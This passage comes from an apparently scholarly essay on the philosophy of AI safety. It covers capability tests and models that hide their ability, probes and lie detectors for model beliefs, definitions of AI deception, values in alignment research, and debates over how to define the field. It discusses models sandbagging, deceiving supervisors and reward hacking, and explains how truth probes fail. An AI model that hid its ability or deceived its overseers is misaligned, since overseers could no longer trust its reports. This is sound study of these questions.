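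A model that hides its ability is a harder case. Suppose a model works out every sum correctly and then adds one. Its answers change when the numbers change and stay the same when only the wording changes, so they count as attempts at addition under the test. Every attempt fails, so an evaluator might conclude that the model can't add. Harding and Sharadin accept that behaviour alone may not show what best explains an output, and that evaluators may have to look inside the model.

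### What a model's internal states represent

When a language model processes a sentence, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. To find out what information they contain, researchers train a probe, a small separate program that takes only the activations as input and predicts some property of the sentence. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) explains that if the probe predicts well, researchers say the model has learned information relevant to that property.

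Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, argues that a model represents a property only if it meets three criteria. Its activations must carry information about the property, the model must use that information to do its task, and it must be possible for the activations to get the property wrong. Finding the information in the activations is therefore not enough to show that the model represents the property.

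For example, suppose a model has to choose the next word after "the man with the children". The right choice is "is" rather than "are", because the subject is singular. An experimenter trains a probe to tell singular subjects from plural ones from the model's activations. If half the sentences have singular subjects, someone who hasn't seen the activations has 1 bit of uncertainty about whether a given subject is singular. If the probe's average loss, the standard measure of its error, is 0.2 bits, the activations carry at least 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 bits of information about this.

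This unsurprisingly meets the information criterion. A reader can tell from the sentence that its subject is singular, so activations that preserve most of the sentence will carry that information even if the model never uses it.

To test whether a model uses the information a probe finds, Harding proposes altering the activations so that probes can no longer tell singular from plural, without changing anything else. A referee for her paper suggested how to interpret the result. Suppose the model gave "is" a probability of 99% and "are" 1% before the change. If it gives each of them 50% afterwards, it was using the information. If the probabilities stay the same, the probe has probably found information that the model doesn't use. If the model instead gives "was" 99% and "were" 1%, it still gives the singular verb the higher probability, so the experimenter has probably changed the tense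 by accident.

Harding includes the criterion about getting things wrong because researchers also want to explain a model's mistakes. She imagines a model that judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, perhaps because it treats "waltzes" as a verb. An experimenter could correct the activations so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun. If the model then becomes more confident that the sentence is grammatical, the explanation was probably right. In another of her examples, the same method could test whether a model assumes that doctors are men.

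No experiment can fully meet Harding's standard, because nobody can check every other property that a change might disturb or every way later layers might use the activations. She treats the definition as an ideal that experiments approach to different degrees, and recommends training several probes and controlling for the factors that appear in rival explanations.

Not all philosophers accept her list. *Representation in large language models* (2025) keeps a nearly identical information condition but drops the one about misrepresentation, arguing that representation and misrepresentation don't explain anything by themselves. This disagreement doesn't affect the experiment with "is" and "are", which concerns only information and use.

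### Beliefs and lie detectors

A lie detector for AI would have to compare what a model says with what it believes. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, explain why the usual ways of finding out what people believe don't work on language models. An economist can offer someone a dollar if P is true or a dollar if Q is true, and see which bet she takes. A language model can't receive a dollar and might not want one. But researchers can read and alter every number inside a model, which they can't do with a person. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore suggest looking inside it for something that marks sentences as true or false. They set four conditions for calling such a thing belief-like, all of which come in degrees:

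- Accuracy: it is mostly right about things the model ought to know, such as whether Paris is in France.
- Coherence: its verdicts on related sentences fit together. If it gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 90% and "Paris is not in France" 70%, something is wrong.
- Uniformity: researchers can read it in the same way whether the sentence is about cities, numbers or job applicants.
- Use: the model relies on it when working out what to say.

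An earlier experiment by the same two philosophers shows why accuracy isn't enough. Two computer scientists, Azaria and Mitchell, had trained probes to tell true statements from false ones with high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that none of the statements contained a negation. They added sentences like "Paris is not the capital of France", and on a set of common facts the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, roughly what guessing would achieve. The probes failed even after some training on other negated sentences. They had learned to detect something that only correlated with truth in the original statements.

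Researchers can easily add negations to the training data, but other properties will still correlate with truth. They can train a probe and test its accuracy only on claims whose truth is settled. The Paris example gets the same label whether the probe tracks "true", "true and easy to verify online" or "true and believed by most Westerners". Coherence doesn't rule out the alternatives, since what most Westerners believe is also fairly coherent.

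This is a serious problem for lie detection, because people most want a lie detector for statements they can't check, and the alternatives give different results on those statements. A probe that really tracks common opinion would wrongly flag as lying a model that sincerely held an unusual view, and would miss one that repeated a popular claim it didn't believe.

Herrmann and Levinstein give the example of a model that interviews job applicants and justifies its recommendations. The model might rely on an applicant's race but give some other reason. A probe tested only on capital cities would be little help in detecting this. An employer would need evidence of uniformity, to know that the probe still worked on claims about applicants, and evidence of use, to know that what the probe found had affected the recommendation.

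Herrmann and Levinstein don't say how much accuracy or coherence is enough, so nobody can use their conditions to certify a lie detector. They also leave open the possibility that nothing in a language model meets the conditions, in which case this kind of lie detector would have nothing to detect.

They report that the failures with negation prompted computer scientists to look for representations that stay coherent when sentences are combined with words like "not" and "and". The experiment prompted this search more than the definition did. Any engineer could have added the word "not", but philosophers who study belief expect beliefs to be consistent, so they had a reason to check.

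### Deception with and without intentions

Philosophers have traditionally held that deceiving someone requires an intention to deceive. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, looks for a definition without this requirement, because people disagree about whether AI systems have intentions and because a system that misleads voters is dangerous whatever is going on inside it.

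He starts from what a listener would believe in "semi-ideal" conditions, where she has seen all the publicly available information on a question and had enough time to think about it. A statement is deceptive if it tends to move her beliefs further from those she would endorse in these conditions.

Suppose a chatbot that sells cars truthfully tells a customer that a car won a safety award, but doesn't mention that a rival car won an award from a more credible organisation. Before the conversation, the customer thought there was a 50% chance that the first car was the safer of the two, and now she thinks there is a 70% chance. If she had seen all the evidence and had time to consider it, she would have said 30%. The chatbot's statement moved her from 20 to 40 percentage points away from that figure, so it was deceptive on Tarsney's definition.

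Tarsney contrasts his definition with one that Ward and colleagues formalised in 2023. On their definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to hold a false belief that the deceiver doesn't share. An investigator would have to show that the car isn't the safer one, that the chatbot didn't believe it was, and that the chatbot meant to mislead the customer. If the chatbot was only imitating the style of car advertisements in its training data, it wouldn't have deceived anybody. The investigator would need a working belief detector and a way to identify intentions, which Tarsney expects to be harder.

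A regulator who wants to protect customers has good reason to prefer Tarsney's definition, since customers are equally misled whether or not the model intends to mislead them. A developer who fears that a model will deceive its supervisors has more reason to care about intentions, because a model that means to mislead will presumably look for another method when someone blocks the first, whereas a model that copies advertisements may just need better training data. Tarsney allows that a system that intends to deceive might do so in a wider range of circumstances.

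His definition also includes cases that few people would call deception. By that definition, a model that sincerely repeats a mistake deceives everyone who believes it. Even a true statement might count, such as when an AI system works out from private data that a bridge is unsafe and says so without giving its evidence. Anyone who believed it would then hold a view further from what the public record supports.

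Tarsney chose the listener's own considered view as the standard, rather than the truth, to rule out paternalism. An AI system could hide evidence about the side effects of vaccines so that people would believe, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe. This wouldn't count as deception if deception meant only causing false beliefs, but it can under Tarsney's definition, provided that people who had seen the evidence would endorse a less confident belief.

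The definition is clear enough to test but laborious to use. An evaluator would have to record what many people believe about many questions before they talk to the model, after they talk to it, and after they do careful research. Tarsney estimates that this would take at least thousands of hours of work for a single model, and calls it "not remotely realistic to do at scale". He proposes training other AI systems to spot misleading statements and add the missing context, and requiring AI-generated content to carry a record of the model and prompt that produced it.

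*Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* (Berger, 2026) still relies on mental states, using a broadened version of propositional attitudes, the family of states that includes beliefs and intentions.

### Values in alignment research

Calling a system "aligned" is also partly a judgement about how it ought to behave. Leonard Dung, a philosopher at Ruhr University Bochum, discusses this in *Values in science and AI alignment research*. Everyone agrees that values affect which topics scientists study, but Dung argues that in experimental alignment research they also affect the results, and more so than in most sciences.

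One reason is that many of the results are what philosophers of science call mixed claims, which are empirical but contain a term that presupposes a value judgement. "This training method makes models more helpful" is an example. Suppose users give high ratings to short, simple answers, although longer and more careful ones would help them more. Training a model on these ratings makes it more helpful if "helpful" means what users rate highly, but may not if it means what helps them. Researchers with different views of helpfulness could therefore reach different conclusions about how hard alignment is.

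Values also affect how much evidence researchers demand. Suppose a strict safety test fails 20 of every 100 safe models and passes 1 of every 100 dangerous ones, while a lenient test fails 2 of every 100 safe models and passes 10 of every 100 dangerous ones. No experiment can show which test to use, because that depends on how much worse it is to release a dangerous model than to hold back a safe one. Safety engineers face the same kind of choice when they set a tolerable level of risk.

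The main objection is that scientists can avoid the problem by making conditional claims, such as "if harmlessness is whatever paid raters judge harmless, then this method makes models more harmless." Such a claim is purely empirical, and anyone who rejects the assumption can ignore the result. Dung replies that, whether or not this could work, alignment researchers don't consistently do it. In a well-known 2022 paper on RLHF, Bai and colleagues let paid raters decide what was helpful and harmless. They acknowledged that ethical, legal and cultural expertise would be useful, but didn't present their main results as depending on the raters' judgement. Dung adds that none of the abstracts of the experimental studies he discusses describes an assumption as ethical.

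He admits that only a full review of the literature could show how common this is, but two reviews suggest that it is not unusual. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, which examines 94 papers, reports that researchers often work on value alignment without specifying what they mean by human values, and seldom consult the disciplines that study them. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, which covers 172 articles, reports that researchers often use "value alignment" imprecisely.

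Dung wants researchers to state their most important value assumptions, point out which ones are controversial, and work out which results depend on them. Bai and colleagues, for example, might say in their abstract that a particular group of raters judged the model to have become less harmful, and check whether other raters would agree. He doesn't ask for a complete list of assumptions, which would be impossible to write. He also thinks transparency isn't enough, since disclosing a bad assumption doesn't fix it. He therefore wants the assumptions examined by ethicists and by citizens' panels, which are representative groups who hear from experts and then deliberate.

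Dung makes a good case for reporting results differently. The case for having philosophers inside the field is weaker, because researchers could state their assumptions clearly and let others judge them. But somebody has to notice the assumptions first, and Bai and colleagues' paper suggests that researchers can notice a value question and still leave it out of their conclusions.

### Whether rough definitions are good enough

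Researchers often make progress without exact definitions. People used thermometers long before anyone could say what temperature was. OpenAI's researchers could see that something had gone wrong in the boat race without first defining reward hacking.

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) describes deception roughly as successfully claiming that false things are true or that true things are false, and notes in a footnote that this is a simplification. That definition would miss the car chatbot, which said nothing false. But the paper is about reducing harmful persuasion in general, and many of the same precautions would make sense however deception was defined. In *AI Deception* (2023), a survey of cases in which AI systems misled people, Park and colleagues describe their interest as "more behavioral than philosophical" and write that debates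 over definitions "will provide little comfort" if AI systems spread false beliefs across society.

They are right about cases where mistakes soon become obvious. Anyone watching the boat could see that it wasn't finishing the race. Rough definitions are riskier when a test is used because nobody can check directly. If a company relies on a lie detector because it has no other way to tell whether a model is honest, it may never find out that the detector was tracking popular opinion. A capability test used to decide whether to release a model has a similar problem, since the company may not learn that the model could do something dangerous until somebody has used it to do so.

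There is little evidence from 2025 or 2026 that safety evaluations have adopted the philosophers' definitions. Technical papers on capability tend to supply their own. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) counts a problem as within a model's capability if the model's probability of solving it is above a threshold. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) defines capability as a consistent pattern over groups of similar questions, and warns against inferring a lack of capability from one failed question. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026) gives a model the correct results of earlier steps, measures how often it gets the next step right, and calls that rate "intrinsic capability".

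These definitions reflect some of Harding and Sharadin's concerns, such as lucky guesses and failures unrelated to ability, but none of them covers whether the model tries to answer. This omission hardly matters for reasoning problems, which models rarely refuse, but it would matter for the 100 chemistry questions, because a model that refuses a question has a low probability of answering it even if it could.

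Research on deception shows a similar pattern. A later survey, also called *AI Deception* (2025), takes its definition from biologists' work on animal signalling and says that a deceptive system induces false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit itself. Tarsney had already objected to an earlier definition of this kind, arguing that it is unclear what it means for an AI system to benefit. None of this proves that evaluators ignore the philosophers, since they could use an idea without citing its source.

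*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* is a position paper about the branch of AI research that tries to work out the mechanisms inside trained networks. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), who include philosophers and computer scientists, want philosophy to be "an ongoing partner" that helps clarify the field's concepts and refine its methods. They describe much of the progress this could bring as still "unrealised".

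## 2025: has the field been narrowed? Harding and Kirk-Giannini's claim and the evidence

Harding and Kirk-Giannini, two of the philosophers who had tested plans for safe AI, came to think that many people defined the field in a way that excluded some of this work. In *What Is AI Safety?*, they report two ways the field has been narrowed. One limits it to catastrophes that future systems might cause, which excludes a computer scientist who filters hate speech from training data. The other limits it to engineering methods, which excludes a lawyer who drafts a licensing rule for the most dangerous models. Someone could accept one limit and reject the other, so each claim needs its own evidence.

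### Three definitions

Harding and Kirk-Giannini compare three definitions of AI safety:

- The Safety Conception: a project is AI safety research just in case its aim is to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems.
- The Catastrophic Conception: AI safety is exclusively or primarily about catastrophic harms from future AI systems.
- The Engineering Conception: safety engineering has a distinctive set of methods, and work falls within AI safety to the extent that it applies those methods to AI.

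Philosophers use "just in case" to mean "if and only if". The Safety Conception therefore includes every project with the right aim and excludes all others, regardless of the size of the harm or the method used. A proof about shutdown buttons counts, and so does a study of how image generators stereotype nurses if its author wants to reduce the stereotyping.

The other two definitions are less strict than they seem. "Exclusively or primarily" covers two quite different views. A fire brigade is primarily concerned with fires, but cutting people out of crashed cars is also part of its job. A field primarily concerned with catastrophe could likewise include research on bias as a smaller but full part. The phrase "to the extent that" makes membership a matter of degree, although Harding and Kirk-Giannini then say that the Engineering Conception excludes certain projects outright.

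### The definition people give and the one they use

Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect that many safety researchers would agree with the Safety Conception if they saw it. They use a distinction from the philosopher Sally Haslanger to explain how those researchers could still work with a narrower definition. A person's manifest concept is the one they believe they use, while their operative concept is the one that actually determines how they apply the word.

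For example, the sports editor of a newspaper might say that a sport is any physical contest with rules. But she sends reports of dance championships to the arts pages and darts matches to the sports pages. Her manifest concept is the definition she gave, and her operative concept is whatever guides her sorting, perhaps "contests that our readers watch in pubs". She believes her definition and may never have noticed that she doesn't follow it.

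Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that people often treat research on algorithmic bias, misinformation, privacy and the concentration of power as marginal to AI safety or as no part of it. This is a claim about the concept of AI safety that people apply in practice. Testing it would require looking at which papers conferences accept, which applicants foundations fund and whom companies put on their safety teams. But the evidence Harding and Kirk-Giannini present consists mostly of definitions and mission statements, which don't show how people apply the concept.

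### Has the field been limited to catastrophes?

There are many such statements about catastrophe. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote Dalrymple and colleagues (2024), who describe "The AI Safety Problem" as the claim that sufficiently advanced systems may threaten humanity's survival or permanently disempower it. According to the AI Alignment Forum, a website where safety researchers discuss their work, the site exists foremost because misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has ever faced. When Harding and Kirk-Giannini quoted Wikipedia's article on AI safety, it began with a broad definition that mentioned accidents and misuse, then said that the field was "particularly concerned with existential risks", meaning risks of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

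Some of their other examples are weaker. One is a 2020 series of posts by Richard Ngo, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. Ngo writes that the key concern behind "technical AGI safety research" is that people might build agents much more intelligent than themselves, whose goals conflict with their own. Harding and Kirk-Giannini take "AGI safety" to be his name for the whole field. He may have meant only a specialism within it, just as a doctor who explains why cancer research matters isn't defining medicine. A 2022 guide by the researcher Samuel Bowman gives their reading some support, because it uses "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably. But Bowman acknowledges that "AI safety" is vague enough to allow other interpretations.

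At least one research agenda used a separate name for the narrower subject. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) called it "existential safety" and acknowledged in its preface that it neglected many other safety and social issues. People write like this when they think the field is larger than their part of it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that their argument also applies to anyone who tries to carve out a separate discipline for existential risk, whatever they call it. But that is an objection to specialisation, which is normal in most sciences, rather than to a narrow definition of AI safety.

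The best evidence about behaviour comes from *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, in which Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues (2024) examine how social, intellectual and organisational practices created and sustain one group of safety researchers. They call it an "epistemic community", meaning that its members share values and ways of producing knowledge. It grew out of overlapping groups interested in existential risk, effective altruism (a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good) and longtermism (the view that protecting the far future is a moral priority).

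Ahmed and colleagues examine the community's work in web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. They illustrate the usual path with an imaginary computer science student who joins a campus group that reads Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, decides to work on the risks of AI, takes a job building language models at a technology company, and reads safety papers on the community's forums in her spare time. They also describe the community's funding. In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried, then a billionaire, committed large sums to its causes through the FTX Future Fund. The fund dissolved when his cryptocurrency exchange went bankrupt, but the community continued to thrive. According to Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, researchers worried about existential risk built their own intellectual ecosystem and may have given up some of academia's strengths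 in doing so.

This tells us more than a mission statement does, because forums, careers and grants help determine what counts as part of a field. But Ahmed and colleagues set out to describe one community, and they say they don't explore parallel ones, such as AI ethics, in depth. Their study therefore can't show how many safety researchers belong to that community. Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote the study's remark that safety practitioners are generally interested in preventing "catastrophic long-term events", and treat it as a description of the discipline. Ahmed and colleagues identified the community partly by its interest in existential risk, so its members' concern with catastrophe is to be expected and doesn't show that safety researchers in general share it.

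The same limit applies to *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), a set of interviews held between March 2023 and February 2024. The interviewer asked which research would reduce existential risk the most, and then what mistakes "the AI safety community" had made. The questions show that the interviewer took the community's purpose for granted, but they are weak evidence of what everyone else in the field would say.

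Published papers give a different impression. For *AI Safety for Everyone*, the computer scientist Bálint Gyevnár and the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh searched two large research databases on 1 November 2023 for papers that combined a term for AI or machine learning with a word beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align". They found 2,666 papers this way and another 117 by following the references of 11 influential papers. They kept 383 after excluding papers that weren't mainly about AI, weren't motivated by a need for safe AI algorithms, or applied only to one narrow use.

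They sorted the 383 papers into eight types of risk. The largest group was about noise and outliers, such as a system that learns badly because some of its training examples are mislabelled. The smallest, which included the few papers on extinction, was about undesirable behaviour, such as a program that tampers with its own reward.

The result depends partly on the search. A search for "robust" will find a great deal of research on robustness, and much of it may come from people who would not call themselves AI safety researchers. The search also left out forum posts and preprints, where the community that Ahmed and colleagues describe publishes much of its work.

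Even so, Harding and Kirk-Giannini would accept the main finding, since they say themselves that most technical safety work consists of experiments on existing models and has no deep connection to catastrophe. This fits awkwardly with their argument that researchers state a broad definition and apply a narrow one, because here the prominent statements are narrow and the published work is broad. Perhaps the statements and the published work come from different people.

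The narrowing to catastrophe is therefore real, but only in one part of the field. That part is influential, with its own funders, forums and career advisers, and its priorities can spread. Bengio and colleagues moved in a similar direction when they dropped bias and privacy from their 2026 international safety report.

### What an engineering definition would exclude

Harding and Kirk-Giannini list four kinds of work that aim to reduce harm but, in their view, don't recognisably use engineering methods:

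- theoretical arguments that rely on ideas such as Bostrom's orthogonality and instrumental convergence theses
- attempts to estimate how large the resulting risks are, including one that Kirk-Giannini co-wrote
- conceptual work on alignment and related moral questions, such as Gabriel's paper on whose values a system should follow, D'Alessandro's on deontology and Thornley's on shutdown
- proposals for governing AI, such as compute-based licensing

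Whether an engineering definition would exclude all this depends on what counts as an engineering method. Harding and Kirk-Giannini themselves count hazard identification and risk analysis as part of safety engineering, and the estimates on their list look very much like risk analysis.

Suppose a valve fails once in 100 uses and its backup fails once in 50. If the failures are independent, both will fail together once in 5,000 uses. Someone can estimate the risk of a catastrophe with the same kind of calculation, by multiplying the chance that a company builds a power-seeking system by the chance that nobody manages to stop it. The engineer has records of how often valves fail, while the other person has mostly arguments and guesses. This weaker evidence is a good reason to trust the second estimate less, but the method is the same.

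Bostrom's arguments are a similar case. Harding and Kirk-Giannini say that much non-empirical research can be thought of as identifying potential harms, which other researchers can then assess and tackle in real systems. That is very close to a definition of hazard identification. Thornley himself considers the shutdown problem more an engineering problem than a philosophical one.

Gabriel's question is a clearer example of work that an engineering definition leaves out, because engineering methods can't answer it. Licensing is harder to classify, since judging a licensing proposal takes both technical and legal knowledge.

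This creates a difficulty for Harding and Kirk-Giannini. If engineering methods are broad activities such as identifying hazards, the Engineering Conception excludes much less than they say. If the methods are specific techniques, such as testing components and calculating failure rates, the Engineering Conception excludes everything on their list, but it is then so strict that they need to show somebody holds it.

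### Does anyone hold the engineering definition?

Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite thirteen works that connect AI safety with safety engineering. They grant that some of the authors claim only that safety engineering has lessons to offer, and say their own interest is in a stronger claim. They don't say which works make the stronger claim, and several would be odd examples of it. One dates from 1995, sixteen years before Yampolskiy proposed the name "AI safety engineering". Yampolskiy and Fox needed Omohundro's philosophical arguments to explain why their subject mattered. Another work is by Hendrycks and colleagues, and Hendrycks's own centre recruited philosophers to the field in 2023.

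Harding and Kirk-Giannini quote only one of the thirteen in support of the strict view, a paper by a team at Google DeepMind. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) propose a way to evaluate systems that produce text, images, sound or video. Harding and Kirk-Giannini combine two passages from it. In the first, Weidinger and colleagues say their approach is "inspired by" one from safety engineering. In the second, about twenty pages later, they say recent systems are breaking down the separation between research on ethical risks and research on extreme risks, and that a sociotechnical approach can help coordinate the two. Harding and Kirk-Giannini conclude that Weidinger and colleagues see both communities as united by "their subsumption within the larger discipline" of safety engineering.

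This isn't in either passage. Weidinger and colleagues place themselves in a tradition of sociotechnical research and then mention safety engineering as a further inspiration, but people can take inspiration from a discipline without joining it. The later passage doesn't mention safety engineering, and it is about coordinating two communities, which doesn't require either to become part of anything else.

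Weidinger and colleagues draw on safety engineering to argue for looking at more than the technology. Older safety methods examined each component of a system separately and treated the sum of the results as an assessment of the whole. This works less well when people and software interact in many ways, so some engineers moved to system safety, which also examines the interactions and the surroundings. Weidinger and colleagues want AI researchers to make the same change. They recommend evaluating a system in three layers, and use misinformation as an example.

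The first layer is capability, where a test might measure how often a model gets facts wrong. But a false answer does little harm if nobody believes it, so the second layer is human interaction. Evaluators might run an experiment to see whether people believe the answer, and whether labeling it as AI-generated makes a difference. The third layer is systemic impact, such as whether people lose trust in the news, which depends partly on whether a society has good fact-checkers.

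Most of the methods Weidinger and colleagues recommend for the second and third layers come from the social sciences, including psychological experiments, interviews, surveys, studies of what users do, economic forecasts and assessments of a system's effects on jobs or the environment. They complain that these evaluations are rare. They reviewed the safety evaluations they knew of up to 10 October 2023 and found that most tested only capability, which they call necessary but insufficient for deciding whether a system is safe. Thus, in the main text that Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite for a narrow view of AI safety, Weidinger and colleagues object that safety evaluation is too narrow.

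Weidinger and colleagues also write that evaluation is "never value-neutral", since somebody has to decide which harms to measure and what result is safe enough. They want legitimate institutions to make these decisions, for instance through expert groups, democratic bodies or deliberation centred on the people affected. Political philosophy has much to contribute here.

One of the co-authors is Iason Gabriel, whose paper on values and alignment is on Harding and Kirk-Giannini's list of excluded work. Co-authors can disagree, but Gabriel is very unlikely to have endorsed the view that his own best-known contribution to AI safety lay outside the field.

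An operative concept can be narrow even if nobody states it, which is why Harding and Kirk-Giannini distinguish operative concepts from manifest ones. But to show that the operative concept of AI safety is narrow, they would need evidence that editors, funders or employers reject work because it doesn't use safety engineering methods, and they give none.

One of their own quotations does narrow the field by method, but to machine learning rather than to engineering in general. As an example of the Safety Conception, they quote a definition by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University. The centre calls AI safety "an area of machine learning research" that looks for the causes of unintended behaviour and develops tools to make systems work safely. Taken literally, this definition leaves out Bostrom, the licensing lawyer, and even a nuclear safety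 engineer who knows how to build a safety case but has never trained a model.

Earlier complaints suggest the same thing. Holtman thought safety researchers were doing narrow machine learning rather than broad engineering, and Vallor and Luger objected that Britain's AI taskforce was recruiting almost entirely technical experts. If these critics are right, the field has left out both philosophers and traditional safety engineers, and it is a mistake to blame safety engineering for the exclusion.

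### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, offer the largest body of evidence about how researchers behave. They collected 102,329 papers published between 2020 and 2025 at twelve conferences: four on machine learning and AI, five on language processing, and three on ethics or on secure and trustworthy machine learning. They kept the papers that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. In a trial, the keyword search let through many irrelevant papers, so they used a language model to discard those whose main subject was neither safety nor ethics, which left 6,442 papers.

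They then gave each paper a score:

score = safety keywords matched / all keywords matched

A paper that scores 1 is "pure safety", one that scores 0 is "pure ethics", and anything in between is "mixed". Each author gets a score in the same way, from all their papers combined. The method is crude because the safety list includes ordinary words such as "testing" and "validation". A paper that matched "racial bias", "fairness metrics" and "validation" would score 1/3 and count as mixed, though most people would call it an ethics paper.

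Roytburg and Miller's headline result is that 83.1% of co-author links stay inside one camp. They describe these as links between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics. But they analysed a network of 4,564 authors with at least two papers, and they report that 51.0% were mixed, 27.0% pure safety and 22.0% pure ethics. It is hard to see how four-fifths of all links could join two people from the same pure group when most of the authors belong to neither.

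Their other figures suggest an explanation. They say that 73.5% of safety researchers' links are with other safety researchers, and 68.2% of ethics researchers' links are with other ethics researchers. If 100 links cross between the camps, they make up 26.5% of the safety researchers' links, so the safety researchers have about 377 links, 277 of them with one another. The same 100 make up 31.8% of the ethics researchers' links, so the ethics researchers have about 314, 214 of them with one another. In total, 491 of the 591 links, or 83.1%, are inside the camps.

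The calculation gives exactly the published figure, which leaves no room for links to anybody else. Roytburg and Miller have therefore presumably either left out the mixed authors or assigned each of them to one camp. If they left them out, the 83.1% excludes about half the authors, including those most likely to work with both sides. If they assigned them to camps, many of the people they call exclusive are not exclusive.

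The separation is still real. If the researchers in this calculation had chosen their co-authors at random, only about half of the links would have stayed inside a camp. Roytburg and Miller also ran statistical tests and found that chance was very unlikely to explain the result.

Roytburg and Miller's claim about bridges between the two fields is weaker. A chain of co-authors often links a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. Their summary says that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but their detailed results are about authors, and show that the top 5% of authors appear in 88.1% of the shortest chains. They conclude that contact between the fields depends on a handful of people.

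But they also ran the calculation after shuffling the "safety" and "ethics" labels, and the top 5% then carried 86.4%. Nearly all of the concentration therefore reflects the shape of the network, in which a few people have a great many co-authors, rather than any division between safety and ethics.

Their results also complicate the picture of two closed camps, because ethics researchers are slightly harder to link to one another than to safety researchers. Within five steps along such chains, 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers are connected, compared with 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each camp and 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers. There is still a gap between the camps, since 21.5% of mixed pairs would have been connected if the labels had been shuffled.

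More importantly for Harding and Kirk-Giannini's claim, the study measures the distance between safety and ethics, not between engineering and philosophy. It includes no philosophy journals, so it misses the special issue on AI safety in *Philosophical Studies*. And a philosopher who writes a paper alone, as D'Alessandro, Gallow and Thornley each did, gains no co-author links from it, however many engineers read it.

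Two groups of researchers can also have few links without either defining the field to exclude the other. Heart surgeons probably write few papers with dermatologists, yet both are doctors. The study supports the recommendation that researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophic harms should work together more, but it is poor evidence of how either group defines AI safety.

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, instead looked at what the two groups write about. They compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 ethics papers, all from two conferences, with those of 1,780 safety papers. No peer-reviewed conference deals only with AI safety, so they took 383 safety papers from existing work and collected the other 1,397 from 35 organisations and individual researchers.

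They found clear differences. Words such as "injustice" are typical of the ethics papers, and "catastrophic" and "backdoor" of the safety papers. But both cover systems nobody can interpret, misleading benchmarks and weak governance, among other problems. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a language model to turn each abstract into a list of numbers, so that those with similar meanings had similar numbers. The two sets of papers grew more alike over the years, mainly because the safety papers moved closer to the average ethics paper. That would be surprising if safety researchers were narrowing their field, though Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that the recent change may partly reflect researchers using the same AI tools to write.

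Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh admit that their way of choosing papers may have biased the results, and one of them did all the sorting by type of risk. But their choice of organisations shows what two researchers who know the field well count as AI safety. Along with Anthropic and OpenAI, they include the Centre for the Governance of AI, the policy research organisation RAND, and the Global Priorities Institute, which was known mainly for philosophy and economics.

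Roytburg and Miller separate safety from ethics differently. They told their language model that AI safety is about "technical challenges" and that AI ethics covers the societal, moral and philosophical implications of AI. They also included "AI governance" and "AI regulation" in their ethics keywords. A paper on licensing AI models based on compute would probably count as ethics in their study, but it could count as safety in Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's if its author worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI.

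## 2025: the argument for defining AI safety by its aim, and whether it succeeds

Even if few people limit AI safety to engineering, we can still ask where the field's boundary should be. Harding and Kirk-Giannini spend the second half of *What Is AI Safety?* on this question and conclude in favour of the Safety Conception, which defines the field by its aim of reducing harm from AI.

### What a definition is for

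Harding and Kirk-Giannini reach this conclusion by conceptual engineering, the philosophical method of asking which concept it would be best to have. Astronomers did something similar in 2006. They had found other objects much like Pluto and had to decide which definition of "planet" would be most useful, and they chose one that excluded Pluto.

A concept can also serve practical goals. Haslanger calls this version of the method ameliorative inquiry, and feminist philosophers have used it to look for accounts of gender that would help to free people from injustice. Harding and Kirk-Giannini judge definitions of AI safety in both ways, by asking how well they serve two purposes:

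- Purpose A: the definition should explain what makes the field's central projects parts of one field.
- Purpose B: the definition should help to reduce the harm that AI systems cause.

Purpose A stops Harding and Kirk-Giannini from changing the subject, because a definition that excluded most of what safety researchers do would describe some other field. A good definition may still have a few surprising results. On Purpose B, they accept that a definition doesn't injure anyone directly, but they think definitions affect harm by influencing which research people prioritise and which experts they listen to when writing policy.

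A definition could serve one purpose well and the other badly. Harding and Kirk-Giannini don't explain how to weigh the two, because they argue that the Safety Conception serves both best.

### What holds the field together

Their argument from purpose A goes roughly like this:

1. A good definition explains what makes the field's central projects belong together.
2. The Safety Conception does this. A philosopher who asks whether machines would seek power and a programmer who builds a detector for unusual inputs are both trying to prevent harm from AI.
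3. A definition based on catastrophe does it badly, because most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models and isn't tied to any particular size of harm.
4. A definition based on engineering does it badly, because engineering methods aren't the best way to study some central questions, such as whether machines would have reasons to harm people.
5. Any other narrower definition would also separate projects that belong together, and any broader one would include projects with nothing to unite them.
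6. Therefore the Safety Conception serves purpose A best.

The case against defining AI safety as the prevention of catastrophe is good. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that language models produce hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both appear in the text they learned from. A field that covered only the bomb-making instructions would separate researchers who are working on the same problem.

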